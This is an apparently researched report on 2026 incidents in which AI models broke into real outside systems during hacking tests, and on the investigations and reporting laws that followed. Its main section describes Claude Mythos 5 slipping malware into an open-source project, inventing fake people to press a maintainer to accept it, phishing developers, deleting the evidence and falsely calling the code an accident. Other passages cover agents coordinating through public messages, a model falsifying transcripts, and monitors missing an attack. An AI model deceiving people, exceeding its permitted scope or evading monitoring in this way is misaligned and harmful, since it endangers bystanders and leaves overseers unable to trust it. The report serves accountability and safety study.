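In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. The machines in those runs also had internet access. In that set, Anthropic found an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

That model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software prevented this, and it tried seven more times during the run. In the meantime it got into an outside organisation's system and read one person's personal information. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others, and considers it the least worrying because the model kept trying to end the task.

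The break-in happened in January, and Anthropic warned the organisation in August. Anthropic does not give the exact dates, but the shortest possible wait, from 31 January to 1 August, is 182 days. Anthropic's post of 31 August mentioned only three incidents, although the company had found the missing transcripts that month. It may still have been confirming the fourth incident or contacting the victim.

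Anthropic explained that it had used an AI agent to search the July transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. In a commentary on 31 July, BTW Media had already warned against calculating a failure rate from the 141,006 runs, and had asked which transcripts Anthropic had kept, what period they covered and what rules it had used to search them. Those questions were justified, since the fourth incident turned out to be outside the set of transcripts searched.

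After finding it, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. The new search included training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", so there may be less severe incidents that Anthropic has not described.

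Anthropic knew of all four incidents before it began its large transcript search. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, wrongly implies that the search came first. Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing to show its records to METR, which had not yet analysed anything.

The large search makes a fifth serious incident less likely but doesn't exclude one. Anthropic reported that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the monitor treated the model's written claims about a simulation as true. The search did flag that attack, so it evidently avoided this error, but Anthropic can only check a search against incidents it already knows about.

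### The terms of METR's investigation

Anthropic described its agreement with METR in a single paragraph of the September assessment. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two can agree to extend it. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

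As written, these terms are much better than those of METR's investigation at OpenAI, where the investigators had six days on site and almost all the data they received came from one week. Access to earlier transcripts would let METR look for the same behaviour before the attacks. But Anthropic could still refuse an extension, whatever it intends, and the paragraph describing the terms doesn't list the questions METR may answer. In July, Anthropic spoke of letting METR run the models involved. In September, it described the access as "wide-ranging" but did not mention running the models.

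The paragraph also omits the terms of publication, including whether Anthropic can review METR's text, what it can remove, and whether METR may tell readers about the cuts. Other agreements between the two organizations give some indication of these terms, but those agreements differ a good deal.

| METR's work | Date | Anthropic's power over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigation of the four incidents | Announced 9 September | Not stated |
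| Assessments with employee-like access | Announced 15 October | No veto; redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment risk | Published 20 October | Veto over publication; redaction of any part |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Published 5 November | Redaction of any non-public information |

Anthropic's announcement gives the terms for the October access. The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes its examples of what Anthropic may remove: customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can describe the cuts publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material. The article adds that METR's assessments will cover incidents as well as risks and practices.

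Six METR employees received access to Anthropic's internal AI tools, along with Anthropic laptops and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, although Anthropic chose METR and a bank cannot choose its regulator.

The review published on 20 October was done under older, stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked the whole text but made no redactions. After feedback from Anthropic, METR made minor changes to the wording and improved some of its methodology, but did not change its conclusions. The three reviewers had started before the October announcement and expected different terms in future.

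The November terms are harder to reconcile with that announcement, because three weeks after promising narrow redaction categories, Anthropic used a much broader right to remove most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of its AI research. The assessment may have had separate terms, or the categories may be broader than they sound. The scope of redaction matters for the incident report because almost everything METR learns about the models' training will be non-public. But Anthropic has already published a full analysis and a transcript of the incident, so it has less left to protect than it did in an assessment of its current research.

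METR had apparently not published its findings on the incidents by early December. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on 4 November. METR's list of updates includes no report on the incidents, but it also omits the August report on OpenAI, so a missing entry is weak evidence that METR hasn't published. An extension would be a good reason for the wait. Until METR publishes, Anthropic remains the only source for both explanations.

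### How the July wording travelled

Reporters had no transcripts on 30 July, so they passed on Anthropic's explanation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Virtualization Review (2026) added Anthropic's claim that the mismatch made the models treat real systems as part of the exercise. Both rightly attributed the explanation to the company, but neither could test it.

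A commentary by the security company Sophos went further and treated a model's awareness of its situation as a security property. It repeated that the newest model had stopped on its own once it concluded its target was real. A security team could easily have inferred that better models will stop themselves, but the 5.5% figure later made that doubtful.

Coverage changed when Anthropic changed its wording. After the August post, TechSpot reported that the company had admitted a "failure of operational security" and that its models were not "perfectly aligned". The Next Web still repeated the older explanation. Its article on the September assessment described both forms of misalignment, but also said that "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it", even though Anthropic had just said that it should not have made such strong claims about belief.

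### Speed against accuracy

Anthropic published its first account seven days after it began looking. It warned the victims and Irregular privately in July, and could have done so even if it had waited for the September analysis before publishing. But the public would not have learned for another six weeks that a company testing several developers' models had left its machines online, and other testers would have had less reason to check their own records.

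The case for waiting is that the first explanation reaches the most people. Anthropic labelled its July post as its current understanding and promised to update it, but news stories rarely include such labels. A company that expects to revise its account later also has little reason to resist the most flattering interpretation of early evidence.

Anthropic could have avoided most of this problem without delaying publication. It needed to tell people promptly what its models had done, how many organisations were affected, and how the machines came to be online. It did not need to classify the cause, so the July post would have been just as useful without the claim about an operational failure. Anthropic could have said, accurately and just as quickly, that it didn't yet know why the models kept going.

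The count of incidents needed similar care. One hurried search had found three, and a sentence on what the search might have missed would have made a fourth less surprising. Anthropic said in September that it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when, but it did not list the criteria.

On 10 September Anthropic corrected two errors in the new assessment, which had overstated how long the malicious package stayed online and how many systems the research model had entered. The July post, written with less time, had given roughly the right duration and the right number of systems.

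## The UK AI Security Institute's own incident, as three parties told it

Anthropic left one incident out of its September assessment and said it would cover it separately. The incident happened at AISI, the British government's testing institute, in late July 2026. During a test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented several people to vouch for it. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, whereas the models at Irregular had got online because of a mistake.

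### The test and the alert

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
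| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs. This rate isn't comparable with the three incidents Anthropic first found among about 141,000 transcripts, because AISI also counted lesser actions, such as opening accounts with outside services. AISI cautions that the 19 actions fall into a few connected behaviours, mostly by a single agent.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 researched the people behind an open-source project, submitted code containing hidden malware, and used fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. It also emailed developers under invented names. When a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent removed the evidence and claimed it had included the code by accident, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence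 of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

Agents in separate runs also found each other through messages they had left in public, and shared accounts and instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions resulted partly from this. OpenAI says its model reused a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed. That agent was evidently Mythos 5.

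The unsanctioned activity began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself. It wrote that it had "identified this behaviour through our own procedures", which is true but gives those procedures too much credit. Somebody publicly challenged the agent's code while the agent was still running, so at least one outsider may well have noticed the attack before AISI did.

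AISI took three days to detect the incident, which is short compared with the months that passed at Irregular. Its decision to run the test in this form is harder to defend. AISI started the test four days after OpenAI announced that OpenAI's models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In its post, it attributes this to advancing capabilities but doesn't discuss whether OpenAI's announcement should have made it check its own setup.

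### Who heard, and when

| Date | Who learned of the incident | Days since detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 July | AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre | 0 |
| By 4 August, exact date not given | GitHub | 7 at most |
| Not given | GitHub users and other affected parties | – |
| 3 August | OpenAI | 6 |
| Not given | Anthropic | – |
| 4 August | The public | 7 |

Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre was briefed. AISI told GitHub before publishing and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had approached. AISI says it also contacted other affected parties. Without dates, it is unclear how long the maintainer waited for an explanation, or whether the people the agents targeted were told before OpenAI was.

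These people needed a prompt warning more than most victims of a break-in, because an agent had lied to them and they might have kept trusting the fake accounts or wondering who was targeting them.

AISI told OpenAI about the incident six days after it was detected and one day before publication. Some delay is understandable, because OpenAI's model had played a small part and AISI had to review more than 212,000 messages to find out what had happened. But Mythos 5's part must have been clear almost immediately, since AISI knew which model it was running. Anthropic's first account of the Irregular break-ins expressed "cautious optimism" about its models. If AISI also waited until 3 August to tell Anthropic, the company published that account without knowing that one of its models had just spent days deceiving strangers. If AISI told Anthropic sooner, the company expressed that optimism despite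 knowing about the deception.

AISI and OpenAI didn't say in their August posts whether either developer had read a draft. OpenAI probably had at least a detailed briefing, because on the day of publication it described parts of the task prompt that AISI's post left out. AISI does not seem to have given the developers much control over the text, since it named both models and reported how many of the actions each had taken.

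AISI also published a 35-page technical report that day. OpenAI had taken five weeks to produce its report on Hugging Face, but it had billions of logs to search, compared with AISI's 122 runs.

### Three statements in August

AISI wrote that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It had given agents internet access so they could download tools, and had not told them to keep away from real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat going outside the intended task as the only way to succeed. AISI added that agents had behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. It described the agents' behaviour as potentially deceptive and more severe than it had expected.

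AISI described disabling safeguards as common practice in testing and stressed that the public doesn't get models in this condition. That is accurate, but a few organisations have Mythos 5 in a similar condition. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers the model to invited users without the safety classifiers built into the public version, Fable 5. Anthropic confirmed later in August that these partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. AISI's reassurance therefore applies more to ordinary customers than to people whom the partners' agents might encounter.

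Of the three accounts, OpenAI's was the least critical of the models. OpenAI attributed the incident to "testing configurations and controls combined with the advancing capabilities of the recent models", and did not raise the possibility of misalignment. But it described GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions in more detail than AISI did in its post, and reported that the prompt had named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. This makes the agents' behaviour look worse, since they had been given some boundaries. OpenAI referred to Anthropic only as "another lab".

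In its first statement, which was also about testing, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" on safe ways to test AI agents as they improve, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The company said it would investigate and hoped to learn more from AISI.

On 31 August Anthropic attributed both the AISI incident and the Irregular ones to an operational failure and two alignment problems. Part of that explanation doesn't fit the AISI incident. Anthropic suggested that its models might have doubted evidence that they were on the real internet because their prompts had told them they were offline, but AISI had deliberately put Mythos 5 online.

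Headlines mostly blamed the attacks on the developers' models. The Record led with an "Anthropic AI agent", and Axios with testers who "find more examples" of hacking by OpenAI and Anthropic models, as if AISI had discovered the attacks rather than run them. Willison (2026) instead wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies while running an evaluation". His wording more fairly describes who was responsible for the machines, but it leaves out how much the agents did without being asked.

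### The October analyses

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October, after sharing transcripts and discussing their findings. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. AISI doesn't say whether Anthropic could review or change AISI's text.

AISI (2026) called misalignment "an additional dimension" of the incident. It had covered the security of its tests in another post, and it repeated that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that open internet access had been standard in AISI's cyber tests but no longer was. Anthropic called its own model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported.

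| Statement | Test design | Safeguards switched off | The model's conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, 4 August | Enabled the behaviour "to some degree" | Deliberate and common practice | Persistent and potentially deceptive |
| OpenAI, 4 August | A main cause | Unlike ordinary use | "Advancing capabilities" |
| Anthropic, 4 August | Testing needs "a broader conversation" | Not in the quoted statement | Still to be investigated |
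| Anthropic, 31 August | A contributing cause | Intentional | Two alignment problems |
| AISI, 23 October | Dealt with separately | Off again in the experiments | Likely "motivated reasoning" |
| Anthropic, 23 October | Internet access deliberate, since restricted | Noted as a condition | "A severe form of dishonesty" |

Both organisations blamed the model more in October than they had in August. Anthropic's change is more convincing because it had an obvious interest in blaming the test. AISI had an interest in blaming the model, so its October account is worth checking against what it admitted in August. AISI's wording also shifted slightly in its favour, from saying in August that its investigations "have not evidenced" any real-world harm to saying in October that "no real-world harm was caused".

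Neither party has tested how much the missing safeguards mattered. AISI ran all the models in its October experiments with their cyber classifiers off. Classifiers that look for malware might have blocked the malicious code, but it is less clear whether they would have stopped an agent from inventing people to praise it.

### Replaying the attack

The main question AISI had left open in August was whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. AISI had little evidence at first. According to The Record, it had been reading summaries of the model's reasoning written by a smaller Anthropic model, which at one point appeared to refuse to continue summarising. For the October study, AISI's researchers had the full written reasoning of every model they analysed.

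In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model's software periodically condenses the work so far into a summary, and the model continues from that. They edited the summary from that moment and let the model work from it for up to 50 more turns. Another AI system simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached a real person.

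The original summary had called real people "personas", and the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. In separate copies, they asked the model directly whether an attack would hurt a real person and whether it was in scope.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it went back to the task, it continued the attack in every rerun, even with all 16 additions. "Continuing" here includes preparing a further attack as well as carrying one out. The researchers suspect that Anthropic's alignment training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't confirm this without information about the training.

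The researchers then added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", but Mythos 5 still went ahead in 3 of 25 reruns. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find this concerning, but the other 22 reruns suggest that one explicit sentence might have prevented most attacks of this kind. It might have worked better still in the original prompt, where such limits usually go. With only 25 reruns, the true rate of disobedience could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Similarly, in Anthropic's reruns of the Irregular break-ins, a direct instruction stopped Opus 4.7 completely. AISI had admitted in August that it never told the agents to stay away from real people, and the October experiments make that omission look more important.

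The researchers also examined how the models argued when asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of argument they judged clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the person it was attacking must be part of the exercise. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This pattern is the best evidence in the study for motivated reasoning, because random mistakes would have gone in both directions.

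Most of the other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 never continued it. The finding depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly behaved inconsistently with their answers.

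### Whether newer models behave better

A replay starts with an attack already under way. To see how often models would start one, the researchers wrote 100 fictional security challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. They recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it held back |
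| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
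| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column affects how to read some of these rates. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver anything, but mostly because it saw obstacles, so its zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 also frequently continued the attack in the replay. Some models may be much more likely to continue an attack than to start one, which would be a serious weakness in agents that work from summaries of earlier work. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model ran out of room to continue in 153 of its 200 runs.

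Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked far less, while OpenAI's attacked more with each release. However, GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might be more careful on the real internet.

The improvement in Anthropic's newer models has a similar problem. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment. The newer Claude models did so much more often, and a model that suspects such a test may behave better because of it. AISI says it can't confidently credit better alignment for the change, but it doesn't claim that awareness of being tested explains all of it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) overstates AISI's position by presenting it as disagreeing with Anthropic over whether awareness or better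 training is the explanation. Anthropic is better placed to know what changed in training, but it also has a commercial interest in showing that the newer models are better aligned.

AISI used Claude Opus 5 to run these scenarios and classify the results, even though Opus 5 was one of the models under test. Bias towards Claude can't explain the main result, because a Claude model did worst. It is a bigger concern when comparing the newer Claude models with OpenAI's, and having another company's model grade a sample would have been a useful check.

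### Who investigates a government tester

AISI is the British government institute that developers can call in when their models cause trouble. In this case it investigated its own incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues all worked there. Their main experiments changed what the model knew about its target, and did not examine why AISI had left the internet open or let a faulty prompt into the test. AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts from past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews, but it didn't give a result in the October report.

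AISI planned for an outside review from the start. On 4 August it said that it intended to work with METR on an independent review and that the two were still deciding the scope. Eighty days later, in late October, AISI was "sharing the transcripts and relevant access" with METR, which had apparently not published any findings by early December. METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced in September, covered the four break-ins at Irregular, not this case.

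AISI has not published terms for METR's review comparable to the ones METR obtained from OpenAI. It has not said which questions METR may answer, whether METR can interview AISI's staff, or who may cut text from the review. Transcripts alone would let METR check the claims about Mythos 5, which Anthropic has already examined, but would not show who at AISI decided that open internet access was still acceptable, or whether anybody objected.

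METR is also less independent of AISI than an ideal reviewer would be. AISI is one of METR's supporters, and both organisations depend on the same developers for access to models. METR published harsh findings about OpenAI and Anthropic despite depending on them, so it may well be equally willing to criticise AISI. It also tests agents itself, so an inquiry into AISI's safeguards could set a standard that METR would have to meet.

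It is a little unclear which department oversees AISI. The Record reported in August that the Cabinet Office does, but AISI's page for the October study still placed the institute in the science department. The website is probably out of date after a reorganisation of ministries. The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted law enforcement and whether any affected parties were considering legal action, and got no immediate answer.

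Parliament paid more attention to the developers. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what the attack on Hugging Face meant for Britain's AI safety framework and whether reporting requirements were adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). She did not mention the incident at AISI, the government's own institute, which had disclosed it a month earlier.

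Three days later the minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons that the summer's cases included one reported by "the AI Security Institute itself" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He deserves credit for including it, but he is responsible for the institute, so his statement is not an outside check on it.

MPs could question AISI directly on 13 October, when it gave evidence alongside senior officials. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four developers spoke first. The session opened a long-term inquiry, which the committee announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). Ten days later, on the day the two alignment analyses came out, Ros Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

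The committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims. None of the ten headings is about who checks the government's own tests.

METR can analyse the 212,000 messages, which a committee can't easily read, but it has no power to make AISI answer questions. A committee can make officials explain their decisions in public. It could solve much of the problem by asking METR, or a reviewer with no funding from AISI, to report directly to MPs on the institute's decisions as well as the model's behaviour.

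## What the law required anyone to report

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has a somewhat broader one. All three require developers to report to a government agency, but none requires them to warn the organisation their model attacked or to tell the public promptly.

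### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The table applies these definitions to the attack on Hugging Face and to the hypothetical bookshop whose server a model entered during a test. In the bookshop example, the model copied the shop's customer list and the owner spent $20,000 on repairs.

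| Kind of incident | The bookshop | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), causing death or injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No | Almost certainly not |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No, without an injury | No, without an injury |
| Deception by a model against its developer, to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not | Arguable |

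This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model could break into hundreds of bookshops without coming near either threshold.

The main obstacle to requiring a report under California's AI law was that the attack killed and injured nobody and did far less than a billion dollars of damage, so deleting the law's exception for evaluations would change very little. That exception appears only in the fourth definition and applies to "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, but some reporters thought the attack was exempt because it happened during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation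 OpenAI was running".

Only the fourth definition might have applied, and a lawyer could reasonably argue either way. The agents falsified some of their own transcripts, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, although METR and Redwood Research found only small, obvious cases. The behaviour would also have to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law doesn't explain how to measure that.

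Snow gave the state's view before the investigators learned about the falsified transcripts. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That principle is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the agents deceived OpenAI.

SB 53 also counts deception only when it is "against the frontier developer". In the incident at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 deceived an outside software maintainer, which doesn't qualify. Deceiving an outside tester wouldn't qualify either.

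California had considered a wider definition in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Developers would have had to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acted autonomously without a user's request. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right, though OpenAI could have disputed how much the attack raised the risk of a critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similarly wide definition in 2025, then replaced it with California's narrower one.

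Newsom's spokesperson defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must review the statute's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The required review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

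Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it covered none of the 2026 incidents. Its definition of an incident matches California's, so it would treat the bookshop and Hugging Face cases the same way. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

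| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | The developer | The developer | The provider of the model |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
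| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No duty to publish individual reports |
| The bookshop | Not reportable | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Hugging Face | Not reportable, officials said; arguable | Arguable, had it been in force | Probably reportable, but uncertain |

New York's deadline is shorter and better designed. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger stops a company from delaying its report by keeping an investigation open.

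In both states, though, the deadline depends on somebody noticing the incident. Anthropic found in August that one of its models had broken into an outside system in January. Even if that break-in had been reportable, Anthropic could have notified California seven months after the event and still met the deadline, as long as it did so within 15 days of the discovery. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, but it sets no minimum standard for monitoring tests.

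Both states also exempt the reports from public-records requests, although officials may share them with other government bodies. If SB 53 had covered the three break-ins by Google's model, Google would have had to tell California by about mid-August, because it learned of them in late July. The public would still have heard nothing until a newspaper report in September, and the state's yearly summary wouldn't have named Google. A wider definition would have helped officials, but no one else, count the developers affected by Irregular's fault.

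In California, large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a company fails to report, makes misleading statements or breaks its own published safety framework. New York's Act does not give victims a right to sue.

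### The European rules

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

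The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a 2025 document that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, sets deadlines for the Act's requirement to report without "undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The count starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused.

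The Code gives signatories five days to report cyberattacks. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so its deadline would have been 25 July. But the duty may not have applied. The intrusion sounds like a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of its listed harms, and a voluntary code can't widen a statute. The Act also excludes models used only for research and development before release, and OpenAI never released the research model that ran most of the agents. The Code, however, asks signatories to manage risks before release too.

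A cautious signatory would probably have reported the attack on Hugging Face but not the one on the bookshop. Another case is less clear. In May 2026, according to a Reuters report recounted by Mission Local, autonomous agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. The victim was in the EU, but hijacking a single website may not be serious enough to require a report.

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for the gravest risks before releasing it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators. After release, the company must give enough outside evaluators free access, and it may not sue those who follow certain rules. It normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

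The Code's 30-day limit is a large improvement on OpenAI's published contract clauses, which require the company's approval and set no time limit on it. However, it applies to research on models already on the market. Most disputes between testers and developers have been about unreleased models, for which the Code leaves publication to the contract.

### No reporting duty for testers

All these duties fall on the company that trained or supplies the model, so Irregular, METR and Apollo Research have no duty to report. Irregular knew that its open connection had affected four developers, but it didn't have to report this to any of these authorities. A government tester such as AISI has no duty either, because it doesn't train frontier models, and New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies.

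In California, an outside tester may voluntarily report a critical safety incident, since SB 53 lets any member of the public do so. The state must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review the public's. A tester would also have to consider its contract. OpenAI's published clauses allow disclosures that a law requires, but the law doesn't require a voluntary report. A statute requiring testers to report would also release them from confidentiality, which might help more than the report itself.

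New York's law still lets a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. Meta could make that argument about Irregular, whose misconfiguration it blamed for the break-in by Meta's model. That is a reasonable right for a defendant, but a state that received a report from Meta alone would have only Meta's account, as the public did in the first days after Meta's disclosure.

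KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so the owner of the bookshop might have a legal duty to tell customers about the stolen list, even though these AI laws don't require anyone to tell the owner. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their contracts with AI suppliers require notice of incidents that start in a supplier's environment. That can help a supplier's customers, but the companies that models broke into during Irregular's tests had not agreed to any test, and most had probably never heard of Irregular.

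California has started to regulate AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a registry by 2029, after which only registered people may carry out "covered" audits, meaning assessments of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A hacking test on an unreleased model doesn't sound like such an assessment, so Irregular may not need to register for much of its work.

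### Whether anyone filed a report

No company appears to have said that it reported any of the 2026 incidents under SB 53 or the EU's rules. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about Hugging Face. That communication could have been anything from a formal notice to a phone call.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that no developer's models had met the law's thresholds when it passed. The law's design partly explains her uncertainty. Because reports are confidential and the thresholds are high, an outsider can't tell a company with nothing to report from one that has ignored its duty. The state's first summary, due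 on 1 January 2027, may at least show whether officials have reviewed any reports.

### Questions after the fact

Officials who wanted more information had to ask for it, and many could not compel an answer. On 7 August Senator Blunt Rochester's office sent Meta a long list of questions. The office asked whether Meta had notified any federal agency, when it had told the affected organisation, and what its standard process was for helping victims. It also asked whether any other Meta model had ever gained unauthorised access to outside systems and, if so, why Meta hadn't disclosed it. The office requested complete transcripts and the full instructions given to the model, with a reply by 7 September.

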